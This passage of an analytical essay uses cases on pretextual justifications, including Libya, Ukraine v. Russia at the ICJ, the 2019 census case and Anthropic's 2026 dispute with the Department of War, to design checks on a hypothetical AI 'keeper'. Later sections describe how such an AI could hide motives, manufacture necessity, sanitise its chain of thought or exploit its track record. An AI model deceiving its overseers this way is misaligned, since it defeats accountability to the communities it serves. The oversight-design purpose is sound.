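The fourth and eighth principles address what was missing in Libya. A time limit would have forced the interveners to ask for an extension, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Monitoring would have made someone responsible for asking how a strike in Tripoli protected a civilian in Misrata. But Brazil did not specify who would monitor, what military information they would see, or what would follow if they found a violation. The seventh principle is also hard to reconcile with the fourth, because if an authorization ends only when a new resolution suspends it, an intervener with a veto can keep it in force.

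Western governments objected mainly to another part of the note, which put prevention, assistance and force in a strict chronological order. They argued that a massacre could be over before diplomats had finished the earlier steps. Brazil softened this part in 2012, and the Secretary-General discussed the proposal in a report that year. The Council never adopted a monitoring procedure, and within about two years Brazil had largely stopped promoting the proposal.

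In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria, and Churkin cited Libya as a reason. Russia had its own interests in Syria, including a naval base, and it later made its own claims about protecting civilians in Ukraine, so its complaint about Libya may have been partly a pretext too. But NATO had made the complaint easy to raise by reading its mandate so broadly.

### Can a humanitarian reason restrain a state?

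Libya seems to support the view that protective mandates are easy to abuse, but Goodman argued in 2006 that making states give a humanitarian reason for intervening can restrain them. Although he was discussing interventions without Security Council approval, which are generally considered illegal, his reasoning also applies to authorized ones.

He first observes that states nearly always offer a legal justification when they use force. As long as rescue is not a lawful ground, they have to offer another, such as self-defence. DAWN, a Middle East advocacy group, likewise notes that even a state with sincere humanitarian reasons has a strong incentive to plead self-defence. Legalizing rescue would therefore lead some states to describe their disputes differently.

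Goodman thinks the description matters because some kinds of dispute lead to war much more often than others. He relies on studies of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another without being at war. Researchers classify these disputes by what the challenger openly demands. In disputes from 1816 to 1992 between a major and a minor power, the probability of war was 0.478 when the demand was for territory, 0.122 when it concerned the other state's regime, and 0.091 when it concerned its foreign policy. Between two major powers, the figures were 0.42, 0.056 and 0.177 respectively. Humanitarian demands are closest to those about regime and foreign policy.

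To explain how a stated reason could constrain a leader who doesn't believe it, Goodman draws on the political scientist Jack Snyder's work on "blowback", in which leaders become trapped by their own propaganda. Lord Palmerston, the nineteenth-century British statesman, knew that his rhetoric didn't match reality, but he sometimes felt obliged to act on it because many of his supporters believed it. A leader who rallies the public to save foreigners may similarly find that the public won't support a war for another purpose, or will accept a compromise once the foreigners are safe.

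Goodman's recent examples are Kosovo and Iraq. NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo ended with real concessions to Serbia, such as not promising Kosovo a referendum on independence. The United States presented the 2003 invasion of Iraq mainly as a response to weapons and terrorism, and polls found that only small minorities favoured invading to save Iraqis or spread democracy. The government might have failed to win support on humanitarian grounds alone.

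The argument is weakest where it applies the dispute data to humanitarian claims. The data have no humanitarian category, and researchers classified Kosovo mainly as a foreign policy dispute. Goodman calls his inferences speculative because the studies were not designed to test pretexts. States that demand territory may also already care enough to fight, in which case announcing a different reason would not make them less belligerent. The legal scholar Jane Stromseth, whom Goodman cites, objects that a new legal ground would only give another argument to states that are determined to fight. DAWN adds that states too powerful to be held to account are very likely to use civilian protection as a pretext.

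Libya suggests another problem, that blowback can expand an intervention as well as restrain it. The humanitarian reason restrained the interveners in some respects. They sent no army of occupation, and they had to keep denying that they were removing Gaddafi by force. But once they had told their publics that he was about to massacre a city, a settlement that left him in power became very hard to defend, which made it harder to stop short of regime change.

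The mechanism may not work at all for a keeper. It restrains leaders because they need voters, soldiers and allies to believe what they say. A keeper that needs nobody's cooperation could give a humanitarian reason without risking anything, so the communities would have to make it depend on them, for instance by controlling something it needs to continue an intervention.

### Does motive matter if the result is good?

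Some people think this search for the real reason is misguided. Tesón (2005), in *Ending Tyranny in Iraq*, defended the Iraq war as a humanitarian intervention even assuming its leaders cared mainly about security. He used John Stuart Mill's distinction between an intention, which is what someone wills to do, and a motive, which is the further goal they hope to achieve by doing it. If I pull a drowning woman out of the water because she owes me money, I still intended to rescue her and the rescue was still good, although my motive makes me less admirable.

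Tesón does not excuse everything this way. Someone who frees a slave in order to enslave him again has not rescued him, because he intended the second enslavement too. Tesón therefore doubts that Vietnam's 1979 overthrow of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia was humanitarian, since Vietnam imposed its own harsh dictatorship. He thinks deeds are the best evidence of intention, and he counts the Iraqi elections of January 2005 in the coalition's favour.

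Tesón's main opponent was Kenneth Roth, then the head of Human Rights Watch. In a debate that year, published as the Carnegie Council's *Ending Tyranny in Iraq* (2005), Roth asked the audience to imagine that Iraqi generals had overthrown Saddam Hussein on the eve of the invasion. The generals would be just as repressive, but they would let inspectors confirm that Iraq had no forbidden weapons. Roth was certain that nobody would then have invaded. This is the counterfactual test again, keeping the repression but removing the weapons. Nobody could run the test, but Tesón didn't really contest Roth's answer. He replied that the war had some humanitarian motives too, and that a justification can be valid even if the politicians never gave it.

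*Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness* (2007) describes states' motives as always mixed, and both men would agree. Roth asked only that the humanitarian motive be dominant. He had argued in an earlier essay, *War in Iraq* (2004), that the dominant motive affects many later decisions on which people's safety depends. The US army's chief of staff had predicted that the occupation of Iraq would need several hundred thousand troops, but the Pentagon sent about 150,000. Few of them had police training, and the American administrator disbanded the Iraqi army and police. Looting and violence followed. Roth thought that a government concerned mainly with Iraqis would have prepared better.

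That is plausible, but these failures don't clearly show what the motive was. Roth considers faith in high-tech weapons and wishful thinking among the likely causes, and a sincere rescuer can be prone to both. Libya is also an awkward case for Roth, because the stated purpose was humanitarian from the start and the interveners still left behind a country full of armed militias. Either their motive was not what they said, or a good motive guarantees much less than Roth hoped.

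Still, Roth seems to be right about why motive matters, and Mill's footnote, which Tesón quotes at length, supports him. Mill wrote that a motive affects our opinion of a person especially when it shows a lasting disposition from which useful or hurtful actions are likely to follow. A historian judging a single war can praise the rescue while distrusting the rescuer. Communities under a permanent enforcer can't separate those judgments so easily, because the same enforcer will decide the next case.

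A community and its neighbours could use Roth's reasoning before an intervention instead of after it. If the keeper says it is acting to protect the community, they can immediately list what a protector would do next, such as guarding the hospitals, sparing the local police and handing back control by a certain date. A keeper with another motive might follow the list as long as doing so did little to hinder its aims, so the most informative items would be those that a protector would accept but that would seriously hinder a conqueror.

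## Ukraine v. Russia: asking a court to test the claimed facts

In Cyprus and Libya, nobody had the job of checking whether the danger the interveners cited was real. Ukraine tried to give that job to a court. On 24 February 2022 Vladimir Putin announced a "special military operation". The International Court of Justice's *Allegations of Genocide* (2024) quotes him as saying that its purpose was to protect people who had suffered "abuse and genocide" under Ukraine's government. On 26 February 2022 Ukraine asked the Court, which hears disputes between states, to declare that no genocide had taken place in Donetsk and Luhansk. Ukraine had been fighting separatists in these two eastern regions, together known as the Donbas, since 2014.

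### An unusual request

Ukraine complained to the Court that Russia had falsely accused it of genocide. Drummond, in *Introductory Note to Allegations of Genocide*, observes that the case was unlike any earlier one under the Genocide Convention of 1948, because Ukraine did not accuse Russia of genocide.

Ukraine framed its case this way for a practical reason. The Court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction over that kind of dispute, and Russia had not accepted it for the use of force in general. But both countries were parties to the Genocide Convention, and Article IX allows "any of the parties to the dispute" to bring a disagreement about the treaty's "interpretation, application or fulfilment" to the Court. Ukraine could therefore bring a case over Russia's allegation of genocide.

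Besides a declaration of its innocence, Ukraine asked the Court to find that the invasion and Russia's recognition of two breakaway republics in the Donbas had no basis in the Convention, and to order reparations.

### The order of March 2022

The International Court of Justice issued *Allegations of Genocide* (2022), an order on emergency measures, 18 days after Ukraine's application. Russia did not attend the hearing but sent a document denying that the Genocide Convention had anything to do with the invasion. It wrote that the legal basis for the invasion was self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. It argued that although Putin may have mentioned genocide in his speech, this did not amount to relying on the Convention.

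This was partly true, since Putin had cited Article 51 in the same speech. It also shows how an intervener that gives several reasons can retreat to one that the court has no power to examine. The judges did not simply let Russia drop the genocide allegation. They noted that Russian officials had been accusing Ukraine of genocide since 2014, and that a Russian state body had opened criminal cases that cited the Convention. Two days after the invasion, Russia's envoy to the European Union had said that the legal definition of genocide "fits pretty well".

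The Court then observed that it had no evidence to support the allegation. It also doubted that the Convention authorized a state to use force on another state's territory to stop an alleged genocide. A state that suspects genocide can appeal to the UN's political bodies under Article VIII or sue under Article IX, and Ukraine argued that Russia should have done one of these. One would expect a state that sincerely wanted to stop a genocide to take such steps if it had time, and Russia said the genocide had been going on for eight years.

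The Court voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations immediately, with the Russian and Chinese judges voting against. The order was binding, but Russia did not obey it. The Court had declined Ukraine's request to make Russia report regularly on its compliance, though reports probably would not have changed much.

### What the Court kept and what it declined

In its judgment of 2 February 2024, the Court ruled that it could decide only whether there is credible evidence that Ukraine is responsible for committing genocide in Donetsk and Luhansk, in violation of the Convention.

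Russia had argued that a state can't sue for a ruling that it has followed the rules, that the Court was not a fact-finding body, and that an early ruling on incomplete evidence could protect a guilty state if better evidence appeared later. The judges replied that nothing in Article IX excludes such a request, that establishing facts is an ordinary part of judging, and that any judgment may block a later claim. They admitted the request by 13 votes to 3, but only "in the particular circumstances", without recognizing a general right to such a ruling. Ukraine was at war, and Russia had acted against it with the stated purpose of preventing and punishing genocide.

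Russia's worry about early rulings deserves more attention with a keeper. A community hiding a weapon could ask for a ruling before anyone had searched properly, then use it to fend off the keeper for years. A tribunal could limit this risk by ruling only on a particular place and date, so a finding about one dock in March would not protect the community in April.

The Court declined, by 12 votes to 4, to decide whether Russia's invasion and its recognition of the two republics violated the Convention. Ukraine argued that states must carry out their duty to prevent genocide in good faith and within the limits of international law, so a state that uses a false allegation of genocide as a pretext for war breaches that duty. Most of the 32 states that joined the case to argue about the Convention's meaning agreed with Ukraine.

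The Court answered that even if Ukraine proved all its allegations about Russia's conduct, it would not show a breach of the articles it cited. Those articles require states to prevent and punish genocide, and Ukraine did not allege that Russia had failed to do so. Good faith governs how a state performs an obligation but does not create a new one. A state that invokes a treaty abusively loses the argument based on it, but does not breach the treaty by doing so. The limits on force come from other rules, which the Convention does not incorporate. The Court added that states remain responsible for unlawful acts even where no court has jurisdiction.

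The Court never decided whether the allegation was a pretext, because it read the Convention as not prohibiting pretexts. A keeper's mandate could avoid this gap fairly easily by making it a breach to invoke the mandate on a claim the keeper knows is false, and by giving the tribunal jurisdiction over the whole intervention instead of only the allegation behind it.

### The case in 2026

Russia filed its written defence in November 2024 and included counter-claims that Ukraine had itself violated the Genocide Convention. Ruseishvili and Solomakha (2026) count eight counter-claims. The judges admitted them by 11 votes to 4 on 5 December 2025, according to the International Court of Justice's press release *Genocide under the Convention* (2025). The judges reasoned that both sides' claims concern the same facts and the same treaty, and that Russia intends to use mostly the same evidence to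 refute Ukraine's claim and support its own.

The order was procedural, and the Court has still not ruled on whether any genocide took place. Even so, a Russian diplomat told the UN Security Council in July 2026 that Ukraine was now "a defendant in a case of genocide", according to TASS's *Ukraine repeatedly fails at International Court of Justice*.

Ukraine's next written argument is due on 7 December 2026 and Russia's answer a year later. A judgment is therefore unlikely before 2028, about six years after the invasion.

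Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and its partners argue that the Court has let Russia turn the case into a broad attack on Ukraine. Ruseishvili and Solomakha also object that Ukraine's surviving claim asks only for a declaration, while Russia wants the Court to hold Ukraine responsible for violations. The added delay is a real drawback, and a community considering suing a keeper would have to expect accusations in return.

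But the counter-claims also put the burden on Russia to prove what it had only asserted. Foysal (2026) points this out in *The Ukrainian Genocide Allegations Case Revisited after the Russia’s Counter-claims Admissibility Order*, and adds that Russia must meet the demanding standard of "fully conclusive" evidence.

Russia could have sued under Article IX at any time after 2014. It told the Court during the preliminary stage that it had never sought to invoke Ukraine's responsibility under the Convention, and it made a formal claim only after Ukraine had sued. This suggests, but only weakly, that Russia did not take its own allegation very seriously. States avoid courts for many reasons, and Russia said its criminal investigations were still under way.

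### What a ruling on the fact can do

Ukraine could ask whether there had been a genocide without showing why Putin invaded. In the same way, the community with the disabled shipyard could ask a tribunal whether the yard contained a weapon without knowing how the keeper reached its decision. Courts sometimes make findings about motive, as in the 2019 US census case, but a claimed fact is usually easier to test.

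If the tribunal finds no weapon, the keeper's stated reason for closing the yard fails, but the ruling doesn't show whether the keeper lied. The keeper's next action may help show this, because the keeper can no longer use the original claim to justify keeping the yard closed. An honest keeper would presumably reopen the yard or produce new evidence.

A tribunal of this kind could also catch a keeper that interprets its mandate too broadly. The Court has to establish what happened in the Donbas and then decide whether it meets the Convention's definition of genocide. A tribunal would likewise decide whether a large engine counts as a weapon.

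Testing the claimed facts would not catch a keeper that found a real weapon but closed the yard for another reason, so the community would lose its case. If the keeper had given several reasons, as Russia did, a finding against one would not invalidate the others. The mandate could require the keeper to register all its reasons when it acts, and bar it from relying on new ones later without a new decision.

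### Proving that something did not happen

Ukraine first asked the Court to declare that "no acts of genocide" had been committed in the two regions. By July 2022 it was asking the Court to declare that there was "no credible evidence that Ukraine is responsible". Russia protested that this was a different claim, but the Court treated it as a clarification.

The change considerably reduces what Ukraine has to prove. The first version covers everything that anyone did in two regions over eight years, including in territory Ukraine did not control. The second covers only the existing evidence, and Russia has every reason to present the best of it. But a finding of no credible evidence is also weaker, because something may have happened without anyone finding proof.

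Genocide is especially hard to disprove because it depends on intent. Killing civilians is genocide only if the killers intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part. So the Court may have to decide what Ukrainian officials intended, even though it need not decide what motivated Putin. The law on proving genocidal intent is still developing, and Donets, Farbstein and Tyler (2026), in *An ICJ Case and Genocidal Intent in Russia’s War on Ukraine*, expect the pending case against Myanmar to test it. Communities that want to be able to disprove a keeper's claims should let it act on physical facts, like a warhead in a dock, and not on what it believes they are planning.

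There may also be a gap between the two sides' standards of proof. If Russia's evidence were credible but not fully conclusive, Ukraine could fail to get its declaration and Russia could still fail to prove its counter-claims. Ambiguous scans of a shipyard could easily lead to the same result. The mandate would have to specify who loses in that case. It should probably be the keeper, because it chose to act and probably holds most of the evidence.

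The problem gets worse when the accuser is known to see more than anyone else. Suppose the other communities think there is a 50% chance that the yard held a weapon. If inspectors who would find 95% of such weapons find nothing, that probability falls to about 5%. But suppose the keeper has been right so often that its word alone makes the communities 99% sure. The same inspection result would then lower the probability only to about 83%. To bring it down to 5%, the inspectors could miss only about one weapon in 1,900. A keeper with an excellent record could therefore make a false accusation that others would still believe after almost any search.

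### What a community would need to keep

A community in this position would first need a precise record of what the keeper had claimed. Ukraine could sue only because Russian officials had made dated, public statements about genocide. Russia argued that there was no dispute, partly because Ukraine's foreign ministry had posted its denial on a website only shortly before Ukraine filed the case. The Court rejected this argument, but a community should still answer every accusation promptly, and in a way that the keeper can't deny having received the answer. The keeper's claim also has to name a place, a time and an object, because nobody can show that there is no weapon anywhere in a solar system.

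The community would then need its own continuous records, started before any accusation. For a shipyard, these might cover all the fissile material and engine parts that came in, where they went, and what left. If the accounts balance, the community has evidence to offer, not just a denial. It should deposit copies with other communities as it goes along, because records that appear only after an accusation look like forgeries. Regular visits by outsiders would also help. In the Donbas, monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had reported on the fighting since 2014, and their reports belong to neither side.

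Such records would be expensive and intrusive, and a community with gaps in them would look guilty. A keeper that sees more than the community could also find the gaps and accuse the community of something the records don't cover. The tribunal must therefore be able to demand the keeper's evidence and disregard any claim the keeper won't support. However, a keeper may sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, a difficulty that the nightwatchman proposal raises directly.

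The tribunal must also be able to proceed quickly and without the keeper's participation, as the Court did when Russia stayed away. The Court took only 18 days to state that it had seen no evidence of genocide. A mandate could make an intervention lapse automatically if the keeper did not produce credible evidence within a similar period. But like a fixed expiry date, this rule would not stop a keeper strong enough to ignore it, as Russia ignored the Court's 2022 order.

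## The 2019 US census case: a court rejects a stated reason

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the government because a majority didn't believe the reason it gave for its decision, even though the evidence supported the decision well enough. Ukraine, by contrast, asked a court to decide whether a claimed fact was true.

### The question and the reason given for it

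The United States counts its population every ten years. The count determines how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives and helps divide federal money. Since 1960 the government had asked only a sample of households about citizenship. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask everyone.

Ross said the Department of Justice had requested the citizenship question to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which protects minority voters from districts drawn in ways that dilute their influence. To judge whether a minority group could form a majority in a district, courts look at how many of the group's members are citizens of voting age. The existing citizenship figures came from a yearly survey of about 2.6% of households and were not available for individual census blocks, the small units that make up districts.

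The Census Bureau, part of Ross's department, advised against the question. It predicted that the question would lower the response rate among noncitizen households by about five percentage points, and it recommended taking citizenship data from other agencies' records instead. Eighteen states sued, along with several cities, counties, and advocacy groups.

### What agencies owe the courts

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". To make this review possible, the agency has to disclose why it acted. Judges normally compare the explanation it gave at the time with the administrative record, the materials it considered.

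Courts presume that officials acted properly, and a judge may not reject an agency's stated reason just because the agency may also have had unstated reasons, such as political ones. Judges may inquire into an official's thinking only if the challengers make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior".

This rule is hard for challengers to satisfy, because the best evidence of bad faith is usually in files they can't see until they have shown bad faith.

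### How the challengers got more documents

The record the government filed in June 2018 included the Justice Department's December 2017 letter requesting the question. Shortly afterwards, at the Justice Department's urging, Ross added a memo with "further background". In it, he disclosed that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it.

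The challengers argued that the record must therefore be incomplete. The trial judge ordered the government to complete it, and the parties agreed to add more than 12,000 pages. At the same hearing, the judge allowed the challengers to question officials under oath.

The U.S. Supreme Court later held that this second order was premature, because the challengers had justified only getting the missing documents. But it found that those documents, once produced, largely justified the questioning that took place. Ross himself was never questioned, because the Court had put his deposition on hold. According to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. U.S. District Court*, the Court sent back the separate dispute over this questioning the day after the ruling, with instructions to vacate two earlier orders.

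Each step gave the challengers grounds for the next, but the first depended on a memo the government chose to file. Without the memo, the challengers might never have seen the 12,000 pages.

### The evidence that the reason was contrived

The documents showed that Ross began working on the question about a week after he took office. Nothing from that time suggests he was thinking about the Voting Rights Act. His director of policy didn't know why Ross wanted the question, but thought it was his own job to "find the best rationale".

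The director first tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the Justice Department's immigration review office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. When that failed, he asked staff whether Ross could add the question without any request. Commerce staff also suggested the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which enforces the Act, but the division showed no interest until Ross contacted the Attorney General himself. The division's letter then drew heavily on material from Commerce. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined to meet.

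Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, said that no single step was improper, because new officials arrive with preferences and ask lawyers and other agencies to support them. But he rejected Ross's account of a routine request from another department because it did not match the events as a whole.

The search for a willing agency is probably the most telling part, because it resembles a counterfactual test. The possible justification changed from homeland security to immigration to voting rights, and staff at one point considered adding the question without an agency's request, but the plan to add it never changed.

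The Justice Department's refusal to meet with the Bureau's staff is weaker evidence. A department that needed better data should have wanted to hear about other ways to get it. But Justice Clarence Thomas replied in dissent that the staff openly wanted to talk the department out of its request. Justice Stephen Breyer cited stronger evidence in a separate opinion. The official who wrote the Justice Department's letter had agreed that the question was not necessary for enforcing the Act. Breyer also knew of no case in which enforcement had suffered for lack of more precise citizenship data.

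### Reasonable, but sent back anyway

Before considering Ross's stated reason, the Court decided by five votes to four that adding the citizenship question was a reasonable choice between two imperfect methods. Other agencies' records were missing for about 10% of people. Using those records alone, the Bureau would have to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people with a model that did not yet exist. Adding the question would reduce that number to 13.8 million, but some people would answer falsely.

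A different majority of five then sent the decision back because the explanation was contrived. The Court said it was not holding the decision "substantively invalid", so Ross could have tried again with a genuine reason.

Roberts was the only justice in both majorities. Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh would have let the decision stand. Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan agreed that the pretext was enough to send it back, but they also thought the decision was unreasonable.

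Roberts explained why courts should reject a false reason even when the decision is defensible. Agencies have to give reasons so that courts and the public can scrutinize them, and "accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise". This duty is the main difference from *Whren*, the traffic-stop case, where the police did not owe anyone a truthful account of their motives. If communities want a pretext to count against a keeper, the mandate should make a truthful explanation one of the conditions for a valid intervention.

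The challengers also won without proving what the real reason was. The trial court found that Ross had acted for reasons "unknown but unrelated" to the Voting Rights Act, and it rejected a claim that he had meant to discriminate. Communities could likewise show that a keeper's reason was false without discovering the true one.

Sending the decision back worked partly because the government needed to start printing the forms by the end of June 2019. It dropped the question in July, which the Congressional Research Service (2019) thought would probably make the remaining challenges moot. A keeper might face no such deadline. If it could keep the shipyard closed while it wrote a better explanation, the community would gain little from winning.

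### The dissents

Thomas, joined by Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the agency's sincerity. He thought the evidence showed at most that Ross had several reasons, though a judge who distrusted the administration could arrange the facts to look like a conspiracy. He warned that opponents could attack almost any important decision this way, citing the 2015 rules on internet access, which critics said the regulator had adopted because President Obama told it to. He added that even a failed lawsuit could cause delay and tie up officials in depositions.

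Justice Samuel Alito argued that courts had no authority under the Act to review the choice of census questions. He feared that any of about 1,000 district judges could now order Cabinet officers to answer questions about their motives.

The majority answered that its ruling was narrow. An agency may have unstated reasons as well as its stated one, but here the only stated reason seemed to be invented. Roberts added that courts rarely see such an extensive record, and rarely should, but that judges were "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free".

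This answer limits the number of cases, but it also limits which pretexts the test can catch. As Thomas reads the ruling, a reason is pretextual only if it played no part in the decision. Of the five keepers described earlier, this test would catch the one that responds only to the fast ships. A keeper that gave the weapon a little weight would pass, though it might fail the European Court of Human Rights' test, which depends on which purpose was predominant.

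### When the stated reason is security

A year earlier, in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court had accepted a stated security reason despite much more open evidence of another motive. President Trump had restricted entry from several countries, most with Muslim majorities, saying they posed security risks or shared too little information about travellers. As a candidate he had called for a "total and complete shutdown" of Muslims entering the country. Roberts, again writing for a majority of five, considered such statements but asked only whether the policy could reasonably be understood to rest on a legitimate reason. He found that it could, partly because several agencies had reviewed the countries and the policy's text did not mention religion.

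The two cases came out differently mainly because the Court asked in *Hawaii* whether the stated reason could explain the policy, much as it had in *Whren*, but applied a stricter test in the census case and asked whether the reason actually did. Courts also give presidents unusual deference on national security and the entry of foreigners. A keeper would nearly always cite security and would usually know more than its critics, so a tribunal might well treat it as the Court treated the president unless the mandate required the stricter test.

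### Two rulings on one security reason

American courts applied the census ruling to a stated security reason in 2026, in a dispute involving the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic would not let the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate the company a "supply chain risk" unless it gave in by 27 February. Its chief executive publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

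In March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked these measures, saying that the record "strongly suggests" the reasons were pretextual, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. She ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The statute in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin relied on several kinds of evidence:

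- **Timing.** The department's risk analysis was a four-page memo dated one business day after Hegseth had ordered the designation. The department had not recorded any such concern in the years it had worked with Anthropic.
- **Changing reasons.** An official first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach models already in use, and the government fell back on the risk that a future version might be poisoned.
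- **Conduct.** The day after the designation, the official who had written the memo told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal.
- **Milder measures.** The law required a finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The department asserted this but discussed no alternatives, though it could simply have stopped buying Claude.

Anthropic also claimed that the government had punished it for its public criticism. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it *would* have done the same without the speech, not just that it *could* have. The *Whren* defendants wanted a similar test.

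The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California distinguished two cases that the government had won. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to reach the result its leaders already preferred, but that agency had spent six weeks reconsidering the matter. In a 2026 case brought by a federal employees' union, an appeals court upheld an executive order with a legitimate security basis despite hostile remarks in an accompanying sheet of talking points, finding that the government would have issued the order anyway.

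On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a parallel designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this designation rested on a different statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the statute did not require a bad motive. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with threats like foreign sabotage, not with an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

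The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference. Anthropic had openly trained limits into its model, so under the broader definition the department had a true reason to give, whatever its motive. A keeper with a mandate against anyone who might "manipulate" a shared system would be in the same position.

But the courts also disagreed about the motive, and the evidence is mixed. If the refused contract term was the real reason, accepting it should have prevented the designation. Hegseth's ultimatum implies that it would have, which supports the appeals court. But the government later told Lin that it feared secret changes to the model regardless of what the contract allowed, and she took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have prevented the designation.

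### What an AI enforcer would leave behind

Most of the evidence in these cases existed because large organizations have to write things down and persuade other people, and an AI enforcer might do neither.

| Evidence against officials | What a keeper would leave |
|---|---|
| The decision came before the reason | Little, unless outsiders hold timed logs of what it examined and planned |
| Officials asked others to supply a reason | Nothing, if one system finds the evidence, decides and writes the explanation |
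| The reason changed when challenged | Its public statements, though it could probably keep its story straight better than a department can |
| Conduct did not fit the claimed danger | Its visible actions, such as ignoring the same weapon in another yard |
| Nobody seriously considered milder measures | Its replies, if communities can propose alternatives and it has to answer |

The second row is the most serious loss, because the census case depended heavily on who had asked whom. A mandate could partly restore this evidence by assigning detection, decision and explanation to separate systems and letting the communities record every message between those systems. This would work poorly if all three were copies of one model, because they might reach the same convenient conclusion without exchanging any incriminating messages.

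A keeper's chain of thought is the nearest equivalent to the Commerce Department's emails, but it may be less candid. Ross's staff probably didn't write their emails with a judge in mind, but a keeper would know that the communities might read everything it wrote.

The communities should also get the keeper's full record automatically, without first having to show bad faith. Thomas based the presumption in favour of officials on their oath and on the respect that courts owe another branch of government, and neither applies to a keeper. Disclosure could reveal how the keeper finds hidden weapons, so the most sensitive parts might have to be shown only to a few trusted inspectors. The communities might also be able to rerun the decision with changed facts, as investigators did with a real model in 2026.

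## Merabishvili v. Georgia: necessity, proportionality and hidden purposes

The challengers in the census case had to show that a stated reason was false. Judges can sometimes avoid that question by asking only whether the act was justified, whatever its motive. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), 17 judges considered both the justification and the motive for a former prime minister's detention. They agreed on whether it was justified but split nine to eight on the motive.

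### The four steps of proportionality

Courts in many countries use a proportionality test, which German courts developed, to judge measures that restrict people's rights. The test usually has four steps, and a measure must pass all of them.

Suppose a keeper's scans suggest that a shipyard is building a forbidden weapon that will be ready in 30 days. The keeper can send inspectors, blockade the yard to keep parts out, or seize it.

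The measure must first have a legitimate aim, meaning one the mandate allows. Stopping a forbidden weapon is such an aim, so all three options pass. Pretexts usually pass too. The European Court of Human Rights admits that governments have a "relatively easy task" at this step, even when applicants argue cogently that the real purpose was hidden.

The measure must also be suitable, meaning that it can help achieve the aim. Inspectors could find the weapon and disable it, and a seizure would stop the work. A blockade would help only if the weapon still needs parts from outside. Otherwise, it would hurt the community without delaying the weapon.

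Next, the measure must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work as well. If the community will admit inspectors and they need five days, the keeper may not blockade or seize the yard. If the community refuses but the warhead hasn't arrived, a blockade may be necessary. Seizure is necessary only if inspection is impossible and a blockade would come too late.

Finally, the harm the measure does must not outweigh what it protects. Suppose seizing the yard is the only way left to stop the weapon, but the yard also makes air filters for 40,000 people, and the weapon could destroy only an unmanned relay station. The keeper should then leave the yard alone. If the weapon could destroy a city, seizure would probably pass this test.

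### What this test catches and misses

A keeper that seizes the yard on the first day, while the community is offering to admit inspectors, fails the necessity step. Nobody has to find out its motive, because it fails whether it panicked in good faith or wanted to get rid of the yard's fast ships.

A pretextual seizure can still pass all four steps. Suppose the keeper cares only about the ships, but the yard does hold every part of a city-destroying weapon and the community has turned inspectors away. The seizure passes because an honest keeper could have done the same.

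A keeper could also create the necessity. It could demand inspections on terms that no community would accept, such as permanent access to every home, and treat the refusal as proof that inspection can't work. Or it could notice the weapon on day 1 and say nothing until day 28, when a five-day inspection would be too late. A tribunal therefore has to examine what the keeper knew and offered throughout the 30 days, not just which options remained at the end.

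### A former prime minister in custody

Ivane Merabishvili was Georgia's interior minister for about seven years and then briefly its prime minister. In October 2012 his party lost an election to the Georgian Dream coalition, and he became secretary general of the party, which was now the main opposition.

An investigator arrested Merabishvili on 21 May 2013. Prosecutors accused him of using about €2.4 million of public money to give 21,837 people invented jobs while they campaigned for his party, and of spending ministry money on a holiday house. A judge ordered pre-trial detention because he might flee or pressure witnesses. When he asked for release on 25 September, the judge refused without giving a reason.

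On 17 December, at a hearing on live television, Merabishvili said that men had taken him from his cell at about 1:30 a.m. three days earlier, covered his head with his jacket and driven him to an office. He said the chief prosecutor had asked him there about the bank accounts of the former president, Mikheil Saakashvili, and about the 2005 death of another prime minister, Zurab Zhvania, which officials had blamed on a faulty gas heater. According to Merabishvili, the prosecutor told him that he could leave Georgia if he cooperated, but that his prison conditions would get worse if he didn't.

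The government called the story absurd. Video from the prison's cameras could have settled the question, but officials said the system had automatically deleted it after 24 hours. The Court doubted this for several reasons. The day after the hearing, the prisons minister had said investigators could get the footage if someone opened an investigation, and his ministry's inspectorate asked for it two days later. A former deputy minister who had overseen the camera system said it kept recordings for a month. Even footage from road cameras was still available about 20 days after the alleged removal.

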